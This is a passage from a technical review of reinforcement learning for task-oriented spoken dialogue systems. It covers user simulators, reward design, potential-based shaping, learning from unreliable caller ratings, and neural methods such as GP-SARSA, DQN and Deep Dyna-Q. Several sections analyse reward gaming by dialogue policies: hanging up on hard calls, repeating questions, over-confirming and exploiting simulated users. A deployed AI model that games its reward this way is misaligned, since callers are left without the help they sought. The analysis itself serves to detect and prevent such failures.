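Rewriting the simulator's prompt takes less work, but the one small trial of this among these studies failed. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

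Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical argument for calibration, which here means fine-tuning the simulator on human conversations before training the policy. For a given policy and a conversation of H turns, they prove that

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · δᵢ

J_real and J_sim are the policy's expected returns with real and simulated users, and R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn. The sum runs over turns i from 0 to H − 1, and δᵢ measures how far the simulator's probabilities for the next reply differ from real users' at turn i. An early error counts for more because it affects every later turn. If δᵢ has the same value δ at every turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten.

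This is a worst case, and the actual gap may be much smaller. δᵢ refers to the conversations this policy would have with real people, so a simulator can match its recordings closely and still be wrong about the unfamiliar conversations that a new policy brings about. Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one, that policies learned to exploit this, and that calibration improved results on several tasks. But their method freezes the simulator before policy training begins, so the simulator cannot adapt as the policy changes. Suh and colleagues list this as an open problem for their own method and suggest retraining the simulator periodically, which they did not try.

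A final test on people is the only remedy that does not depend on another model of the user, and it can be small. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. The choice of people also matters. One POMDP system in the Pittsburgh bus trial did far better with speech researchers than with the public.

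## Setting the reward for a task and spotting degenerate policies

A policy can behave badly even with a perfectly realistic simulated user, because its reward favours the wrong behaviour. For tasks such as booking a ticket or finding a restaurant, researchers usually wrote the reward by hand. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites 13 papers from 2014 to 2018 that used rewards with a large bonus for success, a large penalty for failure and a small penalty for each turn. The BUDS reward that Young and colleagues describe gives 20 points for success and subtracts one point per turn, with no penalty for failure. A six-turn call therefore has a return of 14 if it succeeds and −6 if it fails.

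### When hanging up pays

These two numbers make one successful call worth 20 turns. Suppose a call is going badly, and ten more turns would bring a 0.4 chance of success. Continuing is worth 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2, while hanging up is worth 0, so the best policy hangs up. The turns already taken don't affect this choice, because their penalty is the same either way. In general, continuing for k more turns with a probability p of success is worthwhile only if 20p > k.

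The designer can raise the bonus. At 30 points, continuing is worth 12 − 10 = 2, and the system stays on the line. But a very large bonus makes the system keep callers too long. At 200 points, a 6 percent chance of success is enough to justify ten more turns.

A failure penalty also helps, provided it covers calls that the system abandons. If every unsuccessful call loses 20 points, continuing is worth 8 − 12 − 10 = −14 and hanging up is worth −20. But if the penalty applies only when the system finishes the task with a wrong result, hanging up is still worth 0, while continuing is worth less than it was without the penalty. NJFun's builders avoided the problem by not letting the system say goodbye at the start of a call.

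### The price of a confirmation

The reward also determines how sure a system should be before it acts. The earlier calculation with the booking rewards (+10, −10 and −1) put the rest of the call at 9 once a caller had rejected the system's guess, because asking again always worked. Suppose instead that it is worth 7, because the second attempt may need several questions or fail. The system still understands the answer to a confirmation question perfectly. If its guess is right with probability p, the two options are worth

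acting: 20p − 10, as before

confirming: −1 + 10p + 7(1 − p) = 6 + 3p

Acting is better when p exceeds 16/17, or about 0.94. Different costs give different thresholds:

| Change to the reward | Value of acting | Value of confirming | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20p − 10 | 6 + 3p | 0.94 |
| A wrong ticket costs nothing | 10p | 6 + 3p | 0.86 |
| A confirmation costs 3 | 20p − 10 | 4 + 3p | 0.82 |

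(For simplicity, the value of asking again stays at 7 throughout, although new costs would change it somewhat.)

All three thresholds follow from one formula. If a confirmation costs C, a wrong result costs W and asking again is worth V, the system should act when p exceeds

1 − C / (W + V)

The 10 points for a right ticket cancel out because, when its guess is right, the system earns them whether or not it confirms. If confirming has no penalty, the threshold is 1, and the system should confirm unless it is certain. A system that sometimes mishears "yes" is never certain, so without a turn penalty or discounting, nothing in the reward discourages further confirmations.

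The threshold is therefore only as well founded as the reward values used to set it. Williams and Young used +10 and −1 in their toy travel task, and Rieser and Lemon object that this ratio had no empirical basis.

### Fitting the weights to callers' ratings

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997 to estimate such weights from data. People use a system and rate their satisfaction, while the researchers record whether each task succeeded and what the dialogue cost. Costs can concern efficiency, such as the number of turns, or quality, such as how often the system failed to understand. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

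satisfaction ≈ α · N(success) − Σ wᵢ · N(costᵢ)

N puts each measure on a common scale, so the size of a weight shows how much that measure matters. The fitted formula can score later calls without caller ratings, and a learning algorithm can use the score as its reward.

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2011) tested this on ELVIS, the telephone email system that preceded NJFun. The experiment was already in print in 2000. She argued that no single measure was enough, because satisfaction ignores whether the system helped the caller finish a task. Effort depends on the task, and extra effort does not always lead to success. In earlier studies, making callers confirm every utterance reduced satisfaction without necessarily increasing completion.

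ELVIS had three kinds of choice. It could lead the caller through narrow questions ("Select by sender, subject or in order of arrival?") or wait for a request such as "Read me my messages from Kim". It could summarise a folder in three ways. When several messages matched a request, it could start reading the first one, only summarise them, or tell the caller what to say to pick one. Together, these choices allowed 1,062,882 policies. The training version chose at random, and 73 people made three calls each, producing 219 dialogues. After each call, they said whether they had completed the task, and they filled in a satisfaction survey scored from 8 to 40.

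The regression produced this reward, paid at the end of each call:

0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition score − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is whether the caller reported that the task was done, and a rejection is a turn in which the system told the caller it had not understood. The formula accounted for 39 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in calls not used to fit it. Recognition had twice the weight of completion. Neither the number of turns nor the length of the call was a significant predictor, so this reward has no turn penalty.

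The positive weight on rejections is strange because it means that, other things being equal, callers were more satisfied when the system failed to understand them. It may be a misprint or a side effect of the regression, since the recognition score already took rejections into account, and overlapping measures can receive misleading weights. ELVIS could not exploit the positive weight directly because it had only one way of handling rejections. A system that could choose when to reject an answer might have learned to say "I didn't understand you" more often.

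Value iteration on the training calls selected a policy of asking narrow questions and reading the first message immediately. For folder summaries, the policy gave sender and subject together at the start of a call and a shorter summary later. Walker used the shorter summary throughout, since a real service would not know how far the caller had got. Six new people then made 18 calls. The last row of the table shows the standard reward of +20 and −1 applied to the averages.

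| Average per call | Training, ELVIS leads | Training, caller leads | All training calls | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers reporting completion | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Caller's turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| 20 × completion − turns | −4.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 |

Satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 (p = 0.047), although calls became longer. About a third of the gain comes from leading the caller, since training calls where the system did this already averaged 28.9. The rest may come from the other choices or from chance, which can have a large effect with six people. As with NJFun, the baseline was a random policy rather than an expert's design.

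The standard reward would have given the learned policy the lowest score in the table. It would also have scored letting the caller lead above leading the caller, although callers preferred being led. All four averages are negative, so hanging up on every caller would have scored higher. Leading the caller would outscore letting the caller lead only with a bonus above about 64. A bonus of 20 may suit a restaurant search that takes a few turns, but a designer needs to check it before using it for longer calls.

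Walker also says that rewarding completion alone would have shown no difference between strategies, because people could complete the tasks with any version. But the table shows a seven-point gap, so completion might have been enough to identify the better way to lead a call, though it would have been a weak signal for the other choices.

### Ratings from a Wizard-of-Oz experiment

PARADISE requires ratings, and people can normally rate only a system that exists. Rieser and Lemon got their ratings from a Wizard-of-Oz experiment on a music player for cars, in which six people secretly played the system for 21 users who were also operating a driving simulator. These "wizards" could speak or show a list of songs on a screen, but they were not especially good at it, and one showed a driver 142 versions of "Layla".

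The regression predicted how easy users found the task:

task ease = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The presentation score came from four survey questions about how the system had delivered its results. Rieser and Lemon fitted curves relating this score to the number of songs presented. The score peaked at about 15 songs on the screen, but in speech it fell with every added song and was negative from four songs onward.

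In training, a completed task added 118 points and each turn subtracted 20.2, so the reward for success offset about six turns instead of the usual 20. With such weights, hanging up very early in a difficult call would earn a higher score than continuing. The system could not hang up, because it could only ask, confirm or present results.

They trained a policy on about 20,000 simulated dialogues and compared it with one that imitated the average wizard. Seventeen people tried both, typing their requests. They rated task ease at 5.51 out of 7 with the learned policy and 4.78 with the imitation. The learned policy showed an average of 8.7 songs on the screen, compared with 52.2 for the imitation, and its dialogues were slightly shorter. This is good evidence for training on users' preferences over copying what the wizards did, but it doesn't show that the fitted weights were better than hand-set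 ones, because no policy in the trial had been trained on a hand-set reward.

The weights were unreliable. The original formula explained only 14 percent of the variation in ratings. Rieser and Lemon refitted it to the new ratings, once for each policy, and the two new formulas agreed almost perfectly with each other (R² = 0.98) but poorly with the original (R² = 0.22). They still call the reward relatively stable, because longer dialogues always lowered task ease and better presentation always raised it. The formulas also predicted ratings with typical errors of 15 to 18 percent of the scale.

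But task completion was no longer in either new formula. Nearly everybody in the second trial completed the tasks, and a regression cannot estimate the importance of something that hardly varies. A policy trained on either formula would get no reward for completing a task. Designers who fit a reward to a system that works well may therefore need to add the success bonus back by hand.

Ultes and colleagues later replaced task success with interaction quality, a rating of how well the conversation is going. A separate model estimates the rating from events the system can record automatically, such as failed recognitions and repeated prompts. This suits public services, whose operators seldom know what callers wanted and so can't check whether they got it. But it also makes the policy depend on the estimator. If the estimator rates smooth conversations highly whatever their outcome, the policy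 can get a high reward without helping callers.

### A catalogue of degenerate policies

A poor reward produces a degenerate policy only if the algorithm finds the loophole and the system has the actions to exploit it. The table lists four well-known candidates, of which only excessive confirmation appeared in the trained systems described so far.

| Behaviour | Cause | Visible sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
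| Ending early | The remaining turns cost more than the chance of success is worth | Short, failed calls, mostly where recognition is poor | Theoretical: calculations such as the day-and-month example, where closing at once was best |
| Repeating a question | Turns are cheap and the simulated user never loses patience | The same question several times in a row, with no new slot filled | Theoretical |
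| Confirming too much | Confirmations are cheap, or training exaggerated their usefulness | Questions about values that the system already has right | Documented in the music player and in the 2005 bigram policy |
| Reciting every attribute | The success measure checks for missing facts but ignores unwanted ones | Long system turns full of facts nobody requested | Theoretical |

Rieser and Lemon trained the music player on the assumption that it would misunderstand 30 percent of what users said, but tested it on typed input. Because of this mismatch, it confirmed more often than necessary, as did the policy that imitated the wizards, and the extra confirmations made the dialogues longer. This is a mild case, because the same caution would have been sensible with a real speech recogniser. The bigram policy, with its many implicit confirmations, is a clearer case.

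Repeating a question can be rational in simulation. If a simulated user answers with a probability of 0.2 each time, the system needs five attempts on average, and the penalty for them is small compared with the 20 points for success. A real caller might hang up after the third attempt. A simulated user that can hang up, like Pietquin's, removes the incentive to keep asking.

The success measure in the BUDS experiment only checked for missing details, so a system could pass by reading out the address, telephone number and price range of every venue it offered. The reward would favor this, because one long turn loses one point while answering three separate questions loses three. The agenda-based user would not prevent this, since it deletes a request when the system has already supplied the fact. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert guarded against long lists of flights with their presentation cost,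 and the curves for the music player guard against long lists of songs.

More unusual rewards have their own loopholes. Walker describes a programming tutor, planned by Biermann and Long, that would earn more when students responded quickly, on the assumption that a slow response meant the instructions had been hard to take in. Such a tutor could, again only in theory, earn a high reward by giving nothing but trivial instructions.

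Average return is a poor way to detect any of this, because a degenerate policy raises it. Suppose that half of all calls are easy and succeed in six turns, while the other half take ten turns and succeed with probability 0.4. Under the standard reward, a system that never hangs up has an average return of (14 − 2)/2 = 6 and completes 70 percent of calls. If it learns to hang up on the hard calls immediately, its average return rises to 7, but its completion rate falls to 50 percent.

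Reporting completion and length separately would expose the change, especially with a breakdown by recognition quality. Before training, designers can also calculate the return of a few absurd policies, such as hanging up at once or confirming everything twice. If one of these scores better than an ordinary successful design, the reward needs changing.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

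Another drawback of the standard reward is that the system learns whether it did well only when the call ends. Kwan and colleagues name this as one reason learning is slow. A remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards during the call. As examples, they cite a 2013 system that added reward based on social cues from the user and a 2020 system that added reward for actions similar to those in human demonstrations.

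Extra rewards can create new loopholes. Suppose a designer adds two points whenever the system fills a slot. The system can then discard a value it already has and ask for it again. Each time, it loses one point for the turn and gains two for the slot, so the highest-scoring policy never finishes the call.

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising that state is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

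F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Let the potential be 2 points per filled slot, with γ = 1. Filling a slot still earns 2 points, but losing a value now costs 2. A turn that discards a value and obtains it again starts and ends with the same number of filled slots, so it earns nothing extra and still costs a point.

The method works because the extra rewards cancel over a whole dialogue. With discounting, they add up to

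[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state s_T has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the dialogue started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. Similarly, at any point in a call, the Q-value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the actions keep the same order.

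The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. In the example, a call that ends with four filled slots loses 8 points at the last step. If a designer removed that deduction because it seemed unfair, a policy would earn reward just for filling slots, and it might learn to collect four values and end the call without booking anything.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, whereas an arbitrary extra reward may change it. Shaping can also speed up learning considerably if the potentials reflect real progress. However, it preserves any fault in the original reward. If hanging up was the best response to a 0.4 chance of success in ten turns, it still is after shaping, and the system may learn to hang up after less training.

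## Learning from real users who give unreliable feedback

The standard reward gives 20 points for a successful call, so training requires knowing whether each call succeeded. This is easy with a simulated user, because its goal is stored in the program. Learning from real callers is harder because the usual algorithms needed about 100,000 dialogues to train a POMDP manager, and because callers are poor judges of success. Young and colleagues observed in 2013 that when a system asks callers whether it gave them everything they asked for, many say "yes" to be polite, and others say "no" because they had unrealistic expectations.

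### GP-SARSA

In Monte Carlo control, what the system learns at one grid point doesn't help at the next. GP-SARSA shares evidence between similar beliefs, as Gašić and Young (2014) explain in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*. It models the Q-values as a Gaussian process, which gives every combination of belief and action an estimated Q-value and a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty of the estimate. A kernel function determines how closely the Q-values at two beliefs are related:

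k(c, c′) = p² exp(−‖c − c′‖² / 2σₖ²)

Here c and c′ are the lists of features that summarise the two beliefs, and ‖c − c′‖ is the distance between them. Before training, every estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of p. The parameter σₖ controls how fast the relationship weakens with distance. Gašić and Young set p to 4, σₖ to 5, and the standard deviation of the random variation in returns to 5.

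Suppose the first training call consists of a single action, offering a restaurant, and earns 19 points. Ignoring features that only take discrete values, the estimates for offering a restaurant become:

| Distance from the belief in that call | Estimated Q-value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

One call is weak evidence, so even the estimate at the same belief stays far below 19. The estimate at a nearby belief rises more than half as much, and the estimate at a distant one barely rises. The estimates for other actions, such as confirming, don't change.

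In longer calls, each reward links two successive Q-values:

r = Q(b, a) − γQ(b′, a′) + noise

SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. After each turn, the algorithm updates its estimates to account for all the rewards so far.

The system uses the standard deviations to guide exploration. For each action, it draws a random Q-value from a normal distribution with that action's estimate and standard deviation, then takes the action with the highest draw. If confirming has an estimate of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, while offering has an estimate of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, offering gets the higher draw about 23 percent of the time. An action with an estimate of −5 and a standard deviation of 1 would almost never win. This matters with human callers, because purely random exploration would keep exposing them to actions already estimated to be bad.

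With a simulated user, GP-SARSA needed about 10,000 dialogues to match what natural actor-critic achieved after 100,000.

### A trial with 252 paid callers

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained a policy with GP-SARSA on people from the start, in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011). They recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. Each caller was given a task, such as finding a pub in Cambridge that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, telephone number and postcode. At the end of the call, they pressed 1 if they believed they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system began by choosing at random among 11 summary actions and updated its policy after every call.

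Early calls went badly. On 29 May, a caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system answered with the pub's telephone number. When the caller said goodbye, the system tried to confirm that they were looking for a French restaurant. By 4 June, the system could find another caller a suitable pub and give all three details in one reply. After 680 calls, callers rated the system much higher than a random policy, and their ratings were not significantly different from those for a policy fully trained on a simulated user that had taken several person-years to develop.

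The researchers then let training continue to 2,960 calls. The success rate rose and fell instead of leveling off. They describe this as a cycle of about 1,500 calls, but the trial was only long enough for two cycles. After about 1,500 calls, the ratings also stopped following callers' task completion rate. Speech recognition was worse later in the trial, which could explain a lower success rate but not why ratings and completion diverged.

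To investigate, Gašić and colleagues compared the ratings with an objective check of whether the system had supplied everything in the assigned task.

| | Random policy | Policy while training on people | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers reporting success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Success reported when the task was complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
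| Success reported when the task was incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The last row shows that the errors in the ratings depended on the policy. Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily recognise a failure when the system behaves irrationally, but find it harder to recognise one when the system behaves sensibly, and then lean towards reporting success.

Politeness probably explains only part of the disagreement. A caller who forgot to ask for the postcode may believe that the call succeeded, but the objective check counts the task as incomplete. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from callers not following their instructions, which would not be a problem for people calling on their own behalf.

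### Random errors and polite answers

Suppose that one policy succeeds in 80 percent of calls and another in 70 percent, and that 20 percent of success reports are wrong at random. The reported success rates are

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The better policy still has the higher rate, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6. Researchers would need about 150 calls per policy to make the gap twice its standard error if the reports were accurate, and about 500 with these error-prone reports. Random errors in the reports therefore make the shortage of dialogues worse.

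Errors in users' success reports can also change the best policy if the reward includes a turn penalty. Suppose the system receives a 20-point bonus for each reported success and each turn subtracts one point. If 20 percent of reports are wrong, a real success raises the expected bonus by 12 points instead of 20. Now suppose six more turns would bring a 0.4 chance of success. With accurate reports, continuing is worth 0.4 × 20 − 6 = 2 points more than hanging up. With the noisy reports, 0.4 × 12 − 6 = −1.2, so continuing is worth 1.2 points less than hanging up. The system therefore learns to hang up, and collecting more calls doesn't help. A larger bonus would correct this if the designer knew the error rate.

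In a simulation by Gašić and colleagues, giving the system inaccurate rewards 30 percent of the time reduced its success rate much more than errors of up to 50 percent in the user's input. POMDP managers are designed to handle misunderstandings, but this one had no comparable protection against misleading rewards.

Polite answers can do more harm because they are more common after some failures than others. Suppose the policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time is clumsy, and 26 percent of the callers it fails report success, as with the random policy in the trial. The policy that succeeds 70 percent of the time is smoother, and 68 percent of the callers it fails report success, as with the simulator-trained policy. If callers always report real successes correctly, the reported rates are

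clumsy policy: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.85

smooth policy: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.90

The worse policy now has the higher rate. More calls would only make the learning algorithm more likely to choose it. This did not happen in the trial, where the three policies ranked in the same order by rating and by completion rate. But a learning algorithm compares many actions with similar success rates, and a difference in politeness could easily determine which one it chooses.

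### The agreement filter

When researchers assign the tasks, they can compare each rating with the objective check and discard the call if the two disagree. Gašić and colleagues tried this on 1,952 recorded calls from their trial, of which 1,362 passed. They trained one policy on all the calls and another on only those that passed, then tested both with a simulated user. The second did clearly better, despite having 30 percent less data.

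Gašić, Breslin and colleagues applied the filter during live training in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013). Their restaurant guide used the BUDS manager and 129 features, compared with four in the earlier system. Of the first 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed the filter, and learning was smooth. They then compared the policy they had after 1,000 training calls with two policies trained on a simulated user, using about 400 test calls for each.

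| Training | Callers reporting success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 91.2% | 11.6 |
| 1,000 dialogues with people | 96.8% | 13.4 |

The policy trained on people did significantly better than both of the others. Its lead of 3.3 points over the better simulator-trained policy is about twice the standard error. Gašić and Young suspect that the policy trained on 100,000 simulated dialogues had learned to exploit its simulated user, although it could have scored lower than the policy trained on 10,000 by chance.

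The success rates come from callers' ratings, which the researchers had considered too unreliable to train on. The trial also doesn't establish that the filter made learning smooth, because the researchers had changed the dialogue manager, the features and the exploration method as well. In addition, the trial ended after 1,274 calls, while the ratings in the 2011 trial had diverged from task completion only after about 1,500.

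The filter can also leave a ranking reversed, because it discards more failures from a policy whose callers are more polite. In the example above, it keeps all the successes but only the failures that callers report. For every 100 calls to the clumsy policy, it keeps 80 successes and about 15 failures, a success rate of 84 percent. For every 100 calls to the smooth policy, it keeps 70 successes and about 10 failures, or 88 percent. The worse policy still looks better, even though every remaining label is correct. Using the objective check alone would avoid this, but that check is wrong whenever a caller departs from the assigned task.

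Neither the check nor the filter works in a real service, because nobody assigns the tasks. Many callers also won't stay on the line to give a rating. Gašić and Young acknowledge that their training method would not be possible in real applications.

### Estimating success without knowing the goal

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, replaced the objective check with a neural network that judges success from the turns of the dialogue. They trained it on simulated dialogues, where the user's goal is known and each dialogue can be labelled correctly. The network could then supply the success bonus in calls with people, without needing their goals or ratings. The resulting policy was as effective as one trained with the agreement filter. However, this method requires a user simulator, and the network may misjudge behaviour that the simulator never produces.

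*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) removed the need for the simulator. The system learns to predict callers' ratings while it trains the policy, and requests a rating only when its prediction is uncertain.

Dialogues vary in length, so the system first converts each one into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. One neural network compresses 74 features of every turn, including the caller's most likely intention and the system's reply, into the embedding. A second network estimates the original features from the embedding. Both networks are trained on recorded dialogues, without success labels, to reduce the error in these estimates, so the embedding retains the main features of the dialogue.

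A Gaussian process classifier then predicts whether the caller would report success. It works like the Gaussian process in GP-SARSA, so a rating for one dialogue also affects predictions for similar ones. For a new dialogue, the classifier calculates a score with mean μ and variance σ², and converts it into a probability:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a probability. After the first 50 dialogues, the system asks for a rating only if this probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. With μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.2, the probability is 0.91, and the system gives itself the success bonus without asking. If σ² is 3 instead because the system has seen few similar dialogues, the probability is 0.77 and the system asks for a rating.

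The researchers compared four ways of deciding whether a call had succeeded, again with paid callers and assigned tasks. They trained three policies with each method and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of callers who said they had found all the information they were looking for.

| Source of the success label | Training calls 400–500 | Training calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | 85.0 | not tested |
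| Network trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0 | not tested |
| Rating from every caller | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Predicted ratings, asking when unsure | 91.7 | 90.9 |

The last three methods did not differ significantly between calls 400 and 500. With longer training, active reward learning led by a significant 3.8 points, although with three policies per method, some of that lead could be due to chance in training. Its clearest advantage was needing 82 percent fewer ratings. Its three policies used 454 ratings in 2,550 calls, or about 150 each instead of 850.

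The agreement filter ranked last, despite its apparent success in 2013. Su and colleagues point out that it wasted data, needing about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones. It may also have been at a disadvantage because the test measured only the caller's opinion, while the filter trains a policy to satisfy both the caller and the objective check.

In the 2,096 calls where the system had relied on its own prediction, that prediction matched the caller's rating 95 percent of the time. However, callers reported success in 90 percent of these calls, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. The classifier recognised only about half of the 204 calls that callers rated as failures, and the system received the success bonus for the rest.

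Active reward learning also cannot correct for politeness. The classifier treats noise in the ratings as random, so inconsistent ratings of similar dialogues average out. But if most callers politely report success after a certain kind of failure, the classifier learns to count such failures as successes. The ratings used to test the policies would contain the same error.

Su and colleagues call their method the first viable approach to learning in deployed systems without a simulator or a large hand-labelled collection of dialogues. But they did not test it on a deployed system, and they had trained the embedding on 8,565 earlier calls to a restaurant service for the same city. A new service would have to collect such calls before it could use the method.

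In 2011, Gašić and colleagues suggested inferring success from what callers do next, such as making a reservation or hanging up, instead of asking them. A reservation is probably a sign of success, since callers have little reason to book a table out of politeness. Hanging up is harder to interpret, because the caller may have been given the wrong restaurant or may have heard the address they needed.

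## Training neural networks on task and negotiation dialogues

GP-SARSA made it practical to train on people, but designers still had to choose the features that summarised each belief and the dialogue acts available to the policy. Neural networks later replaced the hand-chosen features, and then the hand-chosen acts. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2017) described each state of a cinema-booking conversation with 268 numbers, which covered the latest act on each side, the slots filled so far, the turn count and the number of matching database entries. The network took in all 268 numbers and returned a Q-value for each of 39 dialogue acts, so designers didn't have to work out which combinations of numbers mattered.

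Their starting point was the deep Q-network (DQN). After every turn, a DQN stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory called the replay buffer. It repeatedly draws random batches from this buffer and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

(r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a; θ))²

This turns the recursive equation for Q-values into a training target. Q′ is an older copy of the network, which the algorithm replaces only occasionally so that the target doesn't change with every update. Because the method is off-policy, the buffer can also hold dialogues from another system.

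### Finding the first success

A DQN usually explores by taking a random action some of the time. If a booking needed just four particular acts in order, a random policy choosing from 39 acts would produce that sequence about once in 2.3 million (39⁴) attempts. Real bookings allow some variation in the order, but they often take more than four acts. Lipton and colleagues report that a randomly exploring policy did not complete a single booking in thousands of dialogues. Their reward was 40 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 per turn, so the policy could learn from those dialogues only that short failures lost fewer points than long ones. NJFun did not have this problem because its builders allowed only two sensible moves at each decision point.

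Many researchers first trained the network to imitate recorded conversations by predicting what the system's side had done, then used reinforcement learning. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of imitation alone: the recorded behaviour may not be the best available, the recordings may leave out many situations, and copying each reply ignores its effect on the rest of the dialogue.

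Lipton and colleagues used an easier warm start called replay buffer spiking. They wrote a crude rule-based system, which completed 18.3 percent of bookings, and put 100 of its dialogues into the replay buffer before training. Without these dialogues, none of the methods they compared ever succeeded. Even one successful example could be enough to get learning started. The network mainly learns from the examples that a large reward exists and which states come shortly before it, so it doesn't have to copy the rules. With 1,000 dialogues in the buffer, the policy learned quickly but ended up worse than with 100.

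Their own algorithm, the BBQ network, also explored more selectively. It keeps a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, draws a random set of weights, and takes the action with the highest Q-value under that draw. GP-SARSA applies the same principle by drawing random Q-values. After the same warm start, the best BBQ network completed 50 percent of bookings in simulation, while an ordinary DQN completed 27 percent. The BBQ policy also did significantly better with people recruited from the researchers' own institution. The researchers tried Gaussian processes too, but with 268 numbers per state, these needed an unmanageable amount of memory by around the tenth round of 50 dialogues.

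### Planning with a learned user model

A warm start still leaves a DQN needing many conversations. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, tried to get more out of each one by training a simulated user alongside the policy. This "world model" is a neural network that takes the state and the system's latest act, and predicts the user's next act, the reward and whether the dialogue ends. Each round of training has three steps:

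1. Hold one dialogue with a real user, store it, and update the policy from the stored dialogues.
2. Train the world model on the same stored dialogues, so that its replies become more like the user's.
3. Hold K dialogues with the world model, each with a random goal, and update the policy from those as well.

The task was again booking cinema tickets. An agenda-based simulator took the place of the real user in the first experiment, and people trained the policies in the second. The table shows the percentage of successful dialogues after a given number of training dialogues with the "real" user.

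| Method | Simulator, 100 | Simulator, 300 | People, 100 | People, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 42.6 | 64.8 | 0 | 40.8 |
| Deep Dyna-Q, K = 5 | 60.6 | 73.7 | 46.2 | 56.4 |
| Deep Dyna-Q, K = 10 | 66.2 | 78.4 | 55.6 | 64.2 |
| K = 10, world model never updated | 58.8 | 64.1 | – | – |
| DQN with ten times as many real dialogues | 79.4 | 83.6 | – | – |

Planning helped most at the start. The last row shows what ten imagined dialogues per real one would have achieved if they had been perfectly realistic, so the world model's dialogues were useful but worth less than real ones. If the world model was not updated during training, its benefit was gone by 300 dialogues. Peng and colleagues found that poor simulated experience does little harm early on but is likely to hurt a policy that is already good, and they reduced K late in training. Updating the world model partly remedies this problem,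 known as simulator bias.

The results with people come from only two training runs per method, and the users judged success themselves. The DQN's zero success rate is still informative because the dialogues show how it failed. After 100 training dialogues, it kept asking which theatre and time the user wanted, even though the user had replied by asking which were available. The simulated user continued until the 40-turn limit, while a real user said they no longer needed the ticket. The repetition resembles a degenerate policy, but more training reduced the failures, so too little experience is a more likely cause than the reward.

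### The PyDial benchmark

Researchers had tested most of these algorithms on one or two tasks each, with different simulators, so nobody could say which was best. Casanueva and colleagues built a common test from PyDial, an open-source dialogue toolkit. The test covers three domains: restaurants in Cambridge (3 slots the user can constrain), restaurants in San Francisco (6) and laptops (11). Each domain has six versions, which vary the rate of errors reaching the dialogue manager (0, 15 or 30 percent), how readily the simulated user volunteers information, and whether hand-written rules block unsuitable actions. The resulting 18 tasks all use the standard reward.

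They compared GP-SARSA with three deep methods: DQN, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and a neural version of natural actor-critic (eNAC). They also tested a hand-written policy that used the same belief state. The table gives average success rates after 4,000 training dialogues, over ten training runs.

| Success (%) | GP-SARSA | DQN | A2C | eNAC | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 94.4 | 91.3 | 72.8 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
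| San Francisco restaurants | 81.7 | 66.3 | 38.2 | 74.5 | 90.8 |
| Laptops | 66.1 | 61.0 | 34.9 | 69.4 | 89.1 |
| All 18 tasks | 80.7 | 72.9 | 48.6 | 77.2 | 92.1 |

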